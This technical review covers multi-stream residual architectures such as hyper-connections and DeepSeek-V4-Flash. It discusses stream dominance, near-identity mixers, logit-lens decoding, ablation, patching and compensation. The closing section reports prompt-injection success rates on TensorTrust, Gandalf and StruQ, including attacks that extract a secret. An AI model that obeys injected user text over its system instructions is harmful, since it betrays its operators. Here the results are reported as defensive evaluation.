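If a map of this model coloured each token by the winning stream at one site, it would be mostly one colour. At the median write site, the same stream wins for 98.8% of tokens, so only one or two tokens would have a different colour in a passage of 129 tokens, the length of the cricket passage in the ParScale paper. At the mean consistency of 0.905, neighbouring tokens would match at least 82% of the time even if the colours were in random order, so long runs of one colour would not be evidence of locality.

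A grid coloured by winning stream, with tokens running across and the 86 sites running down, would show mostly horizontal stripes because the winner depends much more on the site than on the token. Colouring each token by the stream that wins at the most sites would probably give most tokens the same colour.

The late feed-forward writes are the most promising place to look for differences between tokens, since about 18% of tokens there have a winner other than the most common one. Winner consistency is calculated separately for each passage, so a site could read stream 0 throughout one document and stream 3 throughout another and still have a perfect score. These measurements used C4, which consists of English web pages, and repeating them on program code or Chinese text might show a dependence on content that doesn't appear here.

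### A dominant stream in smaller models

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found much less balanced stream use in small models. They trained 12-layer models with about 120 million parameters and 24-layer models with about 360 million on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. Their main example is a four-stream, 12-layer mHC-lite model trained on about 1.3 billion tokens.

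In this model, stream 2 soon became dominant, with the largest share of both reads and writes across most of the network. Its vector also grew much longer than the others in the deeper layers. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a stream that receives more of each sublayer's output grows longer and so contributes more to later reads, which reinforces its advantage.

They also examined what the streams contained. One probe treats a stream's vectors for successive tokens as points on a path and measures the average angle at which the path turns. Across many layers, the dominant stream had the smoothest path. Earlier research associates smoother paths with better representations.

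The other probe was a crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild all four streams from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Each feature has a separate vector for each stream, and the researchers assigned the feature to the stream where its vector was longest. In the earliest layers most features belonged to stream 3, and from layer 4 on most belonged to stream 2.

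Like a map of winning streams, this assignment ignores narrow margins. A feature whose vector has length 1.1 in stream 2 and 1.0 in stream 3 counts only toward stream 2. Reconstructing a longer stream also takes longer feature vectors, so unless the researchers first scaled the streams to equal length, the feature counts partly repeat the finding about length. The path measurement is more independent of that finding, because stretching a path doesn't change its angles.

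The imbalance appeared in models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams. It was strongest with two, and 16 streams spread the load more widely but still far from equally. These models used ordinary mHC because mHC-lite needs a weight for every permutation of the streams, or 24 weights for four streams and 40,320 for eight.

Alimaskina and colleagues also trained the main model with five random seeds, and the final losses differed by at most 0.0032. This comparison covers only loss, so it doesn't show that every run developed a dominant stream.

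### Breaking the initial symmetry

The streams start as identical copies. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam et al., 2026) explains that if the maps also treat every stream alike, the streams receive identical training signals and never separate. Something therefore has to make them differ, but in the usual setup nothing controls which stream benefits.

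Alimaskina and colleagues therefore tried a small change called Learned Stream Scaling. Instead of copying the embedding $x$ exactly, the model multiplies it entry by entry by a learned vector for each stream:

$$x^{(s)} = x \odot h_s.$$

The entries of $h_s$ start near uniform values, so the streams begin almost identical. In the 12-layer model, this adds only 3,072 parameters.

The change greatly reduced the imbalance in stream length. It also lowered perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text from OpenWebText.

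| Model | Exact copies | Learned scaling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mHC-lite, 120 million parameters | 26.22 | 25.65 | 2.2% |
| mHC-lite, 360 million | 24.51 | 24.29 | 0.9% |
| mHC, 120 million | 26.44 | 26.08 | 1.4% |
| mHC, 360 million | 24.61 | 22.78 | 7.4% |

The spread between seeds is about 0.3% in perplexity, so the gain in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7.4% gain in the last row is harder to trust without a repeat run, since the same model improved by only 1.3% on validation text from Wikipedia. With four times as much training data, the smaller mHC-lite model still improved by 1.8%.

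These results show that small differences at the start of training can change how the finished model uses its streams. They are weaker evidence that a dominant stream harms predictions, because the learned scaling might help in some other way. The evidence for better balance is also limited to the streams' lengths and doesn't cover their shares of reads and writes.

### Mixers that barely mix

Studies agree much more closely about the residual mixers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhao and colleagues measured an average identity deviation of 0.028, so each stream takes about 5.6% of its content from the others at a typical site. This share is 9.2% in layers 0 to 21 and 1.8% in layers 22 to 42. Much of the mixing happens at a few early sites, and the last large deviation is at layer 22.

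These amounts still add up over many sites. If every mixer in the lower half exchanged 9.2% evenly among the four streams, content written in the lowest layers would be spread almost equally by layer 22. With a 1.8% exchange at each site in the upper half, about 52% of a stream's content at layer 22 would still be in that stream at the top layer. Stream numbers are therefore reasonably reliable for tracking content over short stretches of the upper layers, but not for identifying the stream where content from the lowest layers began.

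Alimaskina and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small scale, with substantial mixing in the first layer and near-identity mixers in later layers. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* examines the largest entry in each row of the mixers, which is 1 in the identity matrix, for a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters. Across the layers, the median of these entries stayed between 0.90 and 1.0 for mHC and mHC-lite, and between 0.98 and 1.0 for KromHC, a variant that builds the mixer from smaller matrices.

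One possible reason is that mixing brings little benefit. When Alimaskina and colleagues trained mHC-lite models with five of every six mixers fixed to the identity, perplexity on OpenWebText went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. *cmHC* makes a similar comparison with even smaller models. Going from one stream to four unmixed streams lowered validation loss from 3.5636 to 3.4742, and four-stream models with mHC and mHC-lite mixers reached 3.4775 and 3.4759. The differences among the four-stream models are within the variation between runs.

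The starting values may also keep the mixers from changing much during training. In mHC-lite, the usual settings initially give the identity a weight of 99.2% and each of the other 23 permutations about 0.03%. The training signal for each permutation is proportional to its current weight, so it starts very small for all but the identity.

*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* suggests another reason: mixing shrinks the differences between streams. In the earlier example with streams of 4 and 2, exchanging 10% narrows the gap from 2 to 1.6. A model that needs those differences may work best if it doesn't mix the streams.

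cmHC finds that mixers stay near whichever permutation they start from, but this doesn't show whether models benefit from mixing streams. A permutation only renumbers the streams, and the read and write maps can adapt to that. So even if mixing has no benefit, training wouldn't push the mixers from that permutation toward the identity. A better test would start from thoroughly mixed streams and allow training to undo the mixing.

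Oldenburg and colleagues ran such a test in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. They froze the weights of OLMo-2-1B, a single-stream model, and trained hyper-connections around its sublayers. The mixers started from the identity, a permutation, uniform mixing or the identity with some added exchange. After 3,000 steps, all four versions had similar losses and had moved towards identity-like mixers. The starting values alone therefore do not explain the identity-like mixers in this setting. But the frozen layers had originally been trained with a plain residual stream, which may be why the mixers moved towards the identity.

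The same study's results are less clear on whether fixing the mixers helps. Fixing the mixers to the identity lowered test loss from 1.35 to 1.33 in one comparison with four streams, but raised it from 1.32 to 1.36 in another.

For models trained from scratch, the cause remains uncertain. Zhao and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a finished model whether changing the mixers would have done little to reduce the loss or the normalisation passed on too little of the training signal. Measurements during training could help distinguish these explanations.

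### How similar the streams become

The four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are identical when they enter the first layer but diverge quickly. From layer 1 onwards, their average cosine similarity is 0.404, ranging from 0.235 to 0.564 depending on the site. If the streams all had the same length and each consisted of a shared part plus an unrelated part of its own, the shared part would account for about 40% of each stream's squared length. The streams become more similar around layers 10 to 13, less similar around layers 27 to 29, and more similar again towards the output. Streams 1 and 2 are the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.560, and streams 0 and 3 are the least alike, with 0.288.

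Peng and colleagues used CKA instead of cosine similarity on their 781-million-parameter model. CKA compares the patterns that tokens form and ignores rotation, so two streams can have a CKA of 1 and a cosine similarity of zero. By layer 12, the streams had split into two groups, with similar patterns within each group. This division faded in later layers, and the streams converged by the final layer. In both models, therefore, the streams become more similar near the output, although the two scores aren't on the same scale.

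How a model acquires its streams also seems to affect how similar they are. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) added streams to ModernBERT, an already trained text encoder, and trained the expanded model for document search. The streams stayed highly similar throughout the network when they all served both training objectives, but diverged in the last layers when they had different objectives. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's streams differ without any such division, so a common objective doesn't by itself keep streams alike. The ModernBERT streams started as copies of a working model's residual stream and had only a short period of training to diverge.

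### Decoding each stream with the logit lens

Similarity scores don't reveal which token a stream favours. The logit lens, the tool that IG-Lens builds on, can also decode one stream at a time, as if that stream were the model's final vector. For stream $s$, with $U$ for the unembedding matrix, it gives

$$p^{(s)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_s)\big).$$

Oldenburg and colleagues used this to show the top-ranked token in each stream at every layer and position of their fine-tuned model. When the model was confident about a completion, the streams showed no sign of specialising. From these displays and from removing streams, they found only limited evidence of a dominant stream.

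That agreement is weak evidence about stream roles in general. Every stream began as a copy of OLMo's residual stream and was decoded with OLMo's own unembedding. The streams are also unlikely to differ in their top token on an easy completion. Text for which the model gives several candidate tokens similar probabilities would be a harder test.

The logit lens has limits even in a single-stream model. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that it effectively assumes the remaining layers contribute nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to match the unembedding, while earlier ones can store a concept in whatever direction suits later computation. A stream that the logit lens can't read in layer 5 may therefore still hold useful information. The tuned lens, a related method, learns a correction for each layer,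 and with several streams it would probably need a separate correction for each stream.

Another problem with normalising each stream separately is that it discards the stream's length. Suppose one stream holds the vector (10, 0) and another holds (0, 1), and that the two entries, once normalised, are the logits of tokens A and B. The first stream then puts A's logit 1.41 above B's, and the second puts B's 1.41 above A's. The model instead normalises the sum of the streams, (10, 1), which puts A's logit 1.27 above B's. The second stream contributes only 0.14 to B's logit in that calculation, a tenth of its contribution under the lens.

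Each stream can also rank a wrong token first even when the streams' sum ranks the right one first. If one stream gives tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 3 and 0, and another stream of equal norm gives them 2, 0 and 3, the lens shows B for the first stream and C for the second, but their sum ranks A first.

### Why the studies disagree about a dominant stream

| Study | Model | Training | Dominant stream |
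|---|---|---|---|
| Alimaskina and colleagues | 120 and 360 million parameters, 12 and 24 layers | From scratch, up to 5.2 billion tokens for the smaller model | One stream through most of the network |
| Oldenburg and colleagues | 1 billion, 16 layers | Fine-tuning around frozen layers | Limited evidence |
| Zhao and colleagues | 284 billion, 43 layers | From scratch, over 32 trillion tokens | Changes with depth |

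Scale could explain part of the difference, because a 43-layer network has more places where one stream can take over from another than a 12-layer network does. The small model's features also moved from stream 3 to stream 2 in its early layers, so the models may differ partly in degree. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also differs from the small models in almost every other way, including its mixture-of-experts layers, and no study has varied size alone over a comparable range.

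The amount of training differs by a factor of at least 6,000. If the proposed feedback loop continued throughout training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash should have the most dominant stream of all, but its reads and writes show no such dominance. Longer training might instead allow a model to learn to use its other streams. Recording stream shares at intervals during a single training run would help test this.

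Initialisation has the best experimental support, because learned scaling changed the balance of streams while the rest of the design stayed the same. In most of their variants, Oldenburg and colleagues also broke the symmetry between streams by initialising successive sublayers to read different streams in rotation. This initialisation favours a different stream at each site and may have kept any one stream from becoming dominant. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash started with the same rotation, training must have changed it considerably, because sublayers of the same type in neighbouring layers now have the same winner 62.5% of the time. With two sublayers per layer and four streams, the rotation would never have given them the same winner at the start.

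Some of the disagreement may arise because Alimaskina and colleagues include the length of each stream in their case for dominance, while the measures Zhao and colleagues use all leave it out. One stream in DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be several times as long as the others and supply most of what the sublayers read, even where another stream has the largest read weight. Multiplying each read weight by the length of its stream would better indicate how much each stream supplies, and this can be calculated from the publicly released model without new training.

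## Removing and restoring streams

A read weight, even multiplied by the length of its stream, describes only what a sublayer receives. The sublayer may make little use of that input, or another stream may supply much the same content. Similarity scores don't measure reliance on a stream either. An intervention tests reliance directly. The analyst runs the model twice on the same text, altering one stream in the second run, and compares the predictions. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the alteration must have caused any change in the predictions.

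The result applies only to the change the analyst made. Deleting a stream's contents, replacing them with contents from another prompt, and cutting the stream's connection to one sublayer can have different effects.

### Ablation, patching and rescue

To ablate, or delete, streams in their experiments on hyper-connections, Peng and colleagues first run the model normally and record every stream's vectors and the matrices that mix the streams. They then run the model again, set two streams to zero at one layer for every token position, and continue with the recorded matrices. Recomputing the matrices from the damaged streams would change the routing, so the result would reflect both that change and the lost content.

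They measure the damage by the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $q$, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

Setting a stream to zero at layer 10 erases what it has accumulated, but later sublayers write to it again.

Activation patching replaces a stream's contents instead of deleting them. The analyst runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies one stream's vectors at one layer from the second run into the first. If the prediction moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that stream was carrying information about the country at that layer. What the prompts share stays roughly the same, so patching mostly measures the effect of their difference.

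Rescue comes from genetics, where biologists disable a gene and then reintroduce it to see whether the lost function returns. Peng and colleagues zero streams $i$ and $j$, then restore stream $i$ from the recorded run and leave $j$ at zero. The recovery is the share of the damage that disappears:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(+i,-j) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(+i,-j)}{\mathrm{KL}(-i,-j)}.$$

As an example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and normally gives A a probability of 90%.

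| Streams 1 and 2 | Probability of A | KL divergence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 90% | 0 | |
| Both zeroed | 50% | 0.368 | |
| Stream 1 restored, stream 2 zeroed | 80% | 0.037 | 90% |
| Stream 2 restored, stream 1 zeroed | 70% | 0.116 | 68% |

Restoring stream 1 brings back 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75%. Recovery measured by KL divergence is 90%, because KL divergence grows more than proportionally with the size of the change.

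Restoring stream 1 while stream 2 stays at zero leaves the model in the same state as deleting stream 2 alone. A high recovery for stream 1 therefore means that deleting only stream 2 does little damage compared with deleting both.

### Pairs of streams in a small mHC model

Peng and colleagues applied this procedure to all six pairs of streams in their 781-million-parameter model, which has 36 layers and four streams. The table gives the average recovery over layers. The last column, which follows from the other two, gives the summed damage from deleting each stream alone as a share of the damage from deleting both.

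| Pair | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Separate damage as a share of joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% | 57% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% | 45% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% | 62% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% | 60% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% | 51% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% | 56% |

After streams 0 and 2 are both removed, restoring either one undoes most of the damage, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. When streams 1 and 3 are both removed, restoring stream 3 recovers 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1, so removing stream 3 alone does almost twice as much damage as removing stream 1 alone. In every pair that includes stream 1, restoring it helps less than restoring the other stream. The researchers found no pair in which each stream helped little alone but restoring both recovered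 the predictions.

But high recovery doesn't prove redundancy. Suppose streams 1 and 2 each add 1 to the margin of A over B, and nothing else contributes. Neither can replace the other, because deleting one lowers the margin from 2 to 1 and deleting both lowers it to 0. The KL divergence is 0.067 after one deletion and 0.328 after both, so restoring either stream gives a recovery of 80%. For very small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so two equal contributions like these would give a recovery of 75%.

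The figures for streams 0 and 2 are close to these values. They are consistent with two streams that hold copies of the same information, but also with two streams that make separate contributions in the same direction. The comparison is rough, because the real model chooses among about 50,000 tokens and the changes are often large, but it shows that 80% and 75% aren't enough to distinguish these two cases.

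A better test compares the changes in the logits before turning them into a single measure of damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two components as

$$I_{\{i,j\}} = \delta z_{\{i,j\}} - \delta z_{\{i\}} - \delta z_{\{j\}},$$

where $\delta z_M$ is the drop in the logits when the components in $M$ are missing. In the example with separate contributions, the margin drops by 2 after both deletions and by 1 after each, so the interaction is zero. If either stream alone could keep the margin at 2, each single deletion would cost nothing, the joint deletion would cost 2, and the interaction would be 2. Applying this to streams 0 and 2 would need only the runs that Peng and colleagues already made.

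The difference between streams 1 and 3 doesn't depend on how one interprets redundancy. It appeared even though the two streams had similar representations by CKA, the score from the previous section that compares the patterns tokens form. CKA ignores the length of the vectors. If stream 3 held exactly twice the vector in stream 1 for every token, their CKA would be 1, but with equal read weights the later sublayers would receive twice as much from stream 3. CKA also ignores the read maps, which can favour one of two streams with the same contents. Peng and colleagues don't test which of these explanations applies.

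Stream 3 does well when restored, but patching showed that it responds weakly to the change of a word. Replacing a single noun, verb or adjective in the prompt changed the predictions more through streams 0 and 2 than through streams 1 and 3, and only stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers. This may be because stream 3 carries content that both prompts share, such as the grammar of the sentence, which deletion removes but patching leaves in place.

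The model is also weak. It was trained on about 3.18 billion tokens, or four per parameter. Peng and colleagues found that it correctly completed only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in the whole distribution instead of the loss of a right answer. The division of work among streams might be different in a model trained for longer.

### Cutting connections in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

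Zhao and colleagues had found that a typical sublayer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses about two streams and that the later mixers barely mix the streams. To test whether the model could do without the weak connections, they altered the maps and left the streams' contents in place.

For the read and write maps, they kept the $k$ largest of the four weights for each token, set the others to zero and scaled up the rest to preserve the total. If the read weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, keeping two gives 0.67 and 0.33. The scaling matters more for writes than for reads. A sublayer normalises its input, so multiplying all the read weights by the same number has almost no effect, whereas smaller write weights would shrink the sublayer's contribution to the streams.

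The residual mixers were either replaced with the identity matrix or each fixed at its average over a large sample of web text. The table shows perplexity on other web text from the same collection, the average score on six benchmarks, and the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Change | Perplexity | Increase | Six-task average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | | 84.22 | 95.75 |
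| Three read weights kept | 11.42 | 2.4% | 83.84 | 94.39 |
| Three write weights kept | 11.46 | 2.7% | 84.17 | 94.77 |
| Two read weights kept | 12.51 | 12.1% | 81.30 | 91.81 |
| Two write weights kept | 12.72 | 14.0% | 77.63 | 58.15 |
| Identity mixers, layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% | 84.26 | 94.69 |
| Identity mixers, layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% | – | – |
| Identity mixers, all layers | 15.88 | 42.3% | 80.94 | 91.21 |
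| Average mixers, layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% | 83.98 | 94.39 |

Keeping only the two largest of the four connections at each site raises perplexity by 12 to 14%, so the third-largest weight matters even though the effective stream count is about two. The smallest weight hardly matters, but that doesn't make any one stream dispensable, because the least-used stream changes from site to site. A stream that loses its connection to one sublayer also keeps its contents, which later sublayers can still read.

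The size of a mixer's weights predicts their effect poorly. The early mixers exchange about five times as much between streams as the late ones, but replacing them with the identity raises the loss about 18 times as much as replacing the late ones. Fixing each early mixer at its average raises perplexity by only 0.2%, so nearly all their measured benefit comes from a pattern that is the same for every token at a given site. A map that coloured tokens by differences in the early mixers would therefore mostly show variation that has little effect on predictions. Zhao and colleagues did not fix the read and write maps at their averages, which would be the corresponding test for a map of winning streams.

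A change that raises perplexity only modestly can still seriously harm task performance. Cutting the write maps to two weights raises perplexity by 14.0%, far less than removing all the mixing does, but it lowers the six-task average by twice as much. Almost the whole drop comes from GSM8K, where the score falls by 37.6 points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changes by 0.03 points. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so small errors may accumulate from token to token. This can't fully explain the drop, because the model kept most of its GSM8K score with all its mixers replaced, despite a much higher perplexity.

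These experiments measure how much a finished model depends on its connections, not how good a model could become if trained without them. Alimaskina and colleagues found that small models trained with most of their mixers fixed to the identity did about as well as ordinary ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash might also have learned to do without early mixing if its developers had left it out from the start.

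### Removals prompt by prompt

Oldenburg and colleagues come closer to measuring how streams affect individual predictions. In their fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B, they zeroed the routing of one stream at a time and measured how much the margin between a correct and an incorrect token changed. The prompts tested subject–verb agreement, capital cities, common phrases and the task in which the model must name the person who receives a drink. The streams' effects varied with the prompt. The researchers don't know whether this variation occurs only in fine-tuned models, because studies of models trained from scratch had not separated their results by type of prompt.

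They also trained versions of the model in which some of the maps stayed fixed at neutral settings. The full model reached a test loss of 1.32. Fixing the read map raised the loss to 1.46, fixing the write map raised it to 1.43, and fixing the mixer raised it to 1.36. With both the read and write maps fixed, the loss was 2.00, exactly the same as OLMo-2-1B's before fine-tuning. That last result follows from the design, because the streams stay identical when reads and writes are equal, and mixing identical streams changes nothing.

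### What to put in a missing stream's place

The usual objection to zeroing a stream is that all-zero streams never occur in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for a component. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the loss of information. This concern is greater for streams than for single attention heads, because zeroing two of four streams removes half of the residual state.

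Replacing a stream with its average over many texts (mean replacement) is milder than zeroing it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the varying part. If a stream adds 1.5 to A's margin on average and 1.6 on one prompt, zeroing it lowers the margin on that prompt by 1.6, and mean replacement lowers it by 0.1. A researcher would use the 1.6 to test whether the model needs the stream at all, but the 0.1 is more relevant to what the stream contributed because of this prompt.

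Zeroing a component and replacing its output with a mean sometimes have similar effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five attention heads most important for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6%, and mean replacement lowered it by 36.3%. The gap is smaller than the variation between samples. However, five heads are a small part of that model, so this is weak evidence that the two methods would also have similar effects on whole streams.

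An average can be unnatural too. If a stream's entry is always 1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value that never occurs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Because no constant carries information about the input, any extra damage from zeros or averages must come from the replacement disrupting the model's later computation, an effect they call spoofing. Applying this method to an mHC model would mean learning one replacement vector for each stream at each layer.

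Patching uses values that the model produced, but their combination can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with points in a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from the centre. Patching a single stream similarly combines one stream from the Italy prompt with three from the France prompt.

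Grant and colleagues call a departure from the model's usual states harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave unused. They reduced these departures by adding a training objective to one patching method that learns which directions to swap, and they describe this as an initial step. Experiments on the maps can avoid part of the problem more simply by using replacements that the design permits. Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixer with the identity matrix or an average of mixers, both of which satisfy the mHC constraint. Their rescaling also keeps the total read or write weight at its usual value.

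### Compensation by the rest of the model

A second objection is that other parts of a model can make up for a missing component. This happens in GPT-2 small on the well-studied task of completing a sentence with the right name. When Gong and colleagues removed the three attention heads that mainly write the name to the output, the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads took over much of the work. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

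To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of deleting each component, once with the main heads present and once with them already removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so damage to the model alone does not explain the result.

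The rescue experiments on streams similarly compare single and joint deletions, but they jointly delete only pairs. If any one of three streams were sufficient, every pair deletion would leave a working copy, and the experiments would miss the redundancy. Four streams have only 15 combinations to delete at a given layer, so an analyst could test them all.

What looks like compensation may also be present before anyone removes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge statements true or false. They took a neuron with a large effect on the verdict and, instead of deleting it, moved its activation in steps from its normal value towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. On their scale, the dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution of a later component $r$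 to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The components with negative slopes were counterweights, meaning that they oppose the neuron's signal in normal operation. When the signal weakens, they oppose it less, which makes them appear to help. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task.

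A single measurement can't distinguish this account from the description of backups as dormant, although the two seem to contradict each other. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 at the halfway dose, as a dormant backup would. Only measurements at doses in between show whether the response is gradual or starts at a threshold. An analyst could run the same test on a stream by scaling it to 75%, 50% and 25% of its normal size before removing it entirely.

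Counterweights also explain why a stream's logit contribution and its removal effect can differ. Suppose a stream directly adds 2 to A's margin, and a later sublayer subtracts 1 in response. Removing the stream also removes that response, so the margin falls by only 1. Both numbers are correct, but only the removal effect includes the later sublayer's response. Peng and colleagues froze the mixing matrices, which prevented the model from compensating by changing how it mixed the streams, but later sublayers could still respond.

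The effect of removing a stream needs a baseline, whichever replacement the analyst chooses. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect with that of deleting randomly chosen components from the same layers, on text not used to select the component. A model with only four streams has too few others for a random sample, so an analyst could instead add a random vector with the same norm as the deleted stream and see whether it does as much damage. The same paper warns that a common way of coding a head's deletion acts after the model has blended the heads. A similar problem arises in an mHC model if the analyst zeroes a stream just after a mixer instead of just before it, because any content the mixer has moved to the other streams remains.

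### From averages to one token

Peng and colleagues divide one average over tokens by another, which gives the most weight to the tokens whose predictions changed most when streams were zeroed. Suppose that zeroing two streams produces a KL divergence of 0.02 on each of nine tokens and 1.82 on a tenth, and that restoring one stream lowers the tenth to 0.02 and leaves the rest unchanged. The total falls from 2.00 to 0.20, so the recovery is 90%, although restoring the stream improved only one token in ten. The published figures also average over layers, so they can't show whether streams 0 and 2 are interchangeable for most tokens or only for a few whose predictions change drastically. Zhao and colleagues also report perplexities averaged over a whole body of text.

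Listing the results token by token would help but would not fully isolate a single prediction, because both groups alter the streams or maps at every position in the text. When stream 2 is missing throughout "The capital of France is", the change in the probability of "Paris" reflects the stream's absence both at "is" and at "France", where its absence affects later positions through attention. To separate these effects, the analyst would have to remove the stream at one position at a time and keep the text fixed, so that no later prediction depends on a changed word.

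The prompt-by-prompt removals by Oldenburg and colleagues meet more of these conditions, because the researchers examine one prediction at a time and name the rival token. But zeroing may disturb the model much more on one prompt than on another. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, removed a different amount of the relevant signal on each prompt. Some of the variation between prompts in the fine-tuned model could therefore come from differences in how much signal zeroing removes, rather than from changes in what the streams do.

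Each of the three groups also studied one main model. A second training run could show whether some stream, whatever its number, usually ends up with a weak role like stream 1's, and whether closely matched pairs such as streams 0 and 2 are common.

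## Training streams to have known roles

Training runs would be easier to compare if each stream had the same role in every run. Developers can arrange this by fixing in advance the kind of text a stream emits, the objective it serves, the facts it receives or the token it belongs to. Analysts can then check attributions against these known roles. Knowing a stream's role may still not be enough, because a stream can emit a word without having done much of the computation that produced it.

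### A column of text for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, fine-tune language models to work on a table instead of a single running text. Each column is a stream with a role, such as user input, thought or visible answer, and each row is one forward pass. In each pass, outside text fills the input columns as it arrives, and the model writes one token in every output column, or a dash where a stream has no output. The model never merges the streams, so there are no merge weights to colour, and each token's column shows which stream produced it.

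To read the table, the model needs each token's position and stream. Its attention layers use rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. Su and colleagues count positions separately in each stream, starting from zero, so the fifth token of the user's message and the fifth token of the model's thoughts have the same position, as if they were simultaneous. To distinguish the streams, the model adds a learned vector for the stream to each token's embedding.

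An attention mask determines what each cell of the table can draw on. For a query in stream $h$ at row $t$ and a key in stream $h'$ at row $\tau$, the rule is

$$M_{(h,t),(h',\tau)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau < t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition depends only on the rows, so every stream can read the earlier tokens of every other stream. In a model with ten streams that have equal numbers of tokens, nine-tenths of the tokens each stream can read come from other streams.

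Su and colleagues relax the rule slightly during training. For speed, they lay the table out row by row as one long sequence and use an ordinary causal mask, which also lets a cell attend to earlier cells in its own row. They call this leakage benign because the model isn't predicting those cells. It does make the streams asymmetric, though. If the order is user, answer, thought, the thought stream can attend to the answer's token in the same row, but not vice versa.

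The timing rules out some influences. If a user types "no math please" in rows 14 to 17, the word the model wrote in row 12 cannot be a response to it. For text in rows before a given word, the design shows only that the text could have influenced that word.

### How much the columns influence one another

Some results in *Multi-Stream LLMs* give indirect evidence about which streams influence the answer. In one demonstration, a user asks for an essay on caffeine and sleep, then interrupts to ask for a haiku about a cat. The change appears in the thinking streams, and the answer stream switches from the essay to the haiku. The user's stream clearly influenced the answer. It is less clear whether the thinking streams did, because the answer stream has direct access to the user's words.

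The results on logic problems are better evidence that one output stream affects another. Two models of different sizes answered 61.25% and 63.55% of the problems correctly when one stream solved each problem while reading it. Their scores were 65.65% and 65.55% when another stream also audited the solution as it appeared. The gain suggests that the solver used the auditor's comments, although the training data for the two versions necessarily differed too.

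One way to measure unwanted influence is with prompt injection attacks, which use text in the user's input to make the model break its system instructions. Su and colleagues trained two models on the same data, one with everything in a single stream and the other with the system prompt, the user's text and the answer in separate streams. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack set | Qwen2.5-7B, single stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, single stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
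|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
| Gandalf | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |

Separating the streams roughly halves the attack success rate on StruQ, so the models make some use of the stream labels. But attacks still succeed 42% of the time on StruQ and almost always on Gandalf, where the attacker tries to extract a secret. These results contradict the paper's claim that malicious user text "structurally cannot override system-level instructions". The mask still lets the answer stream read every earlier word of the user's text.

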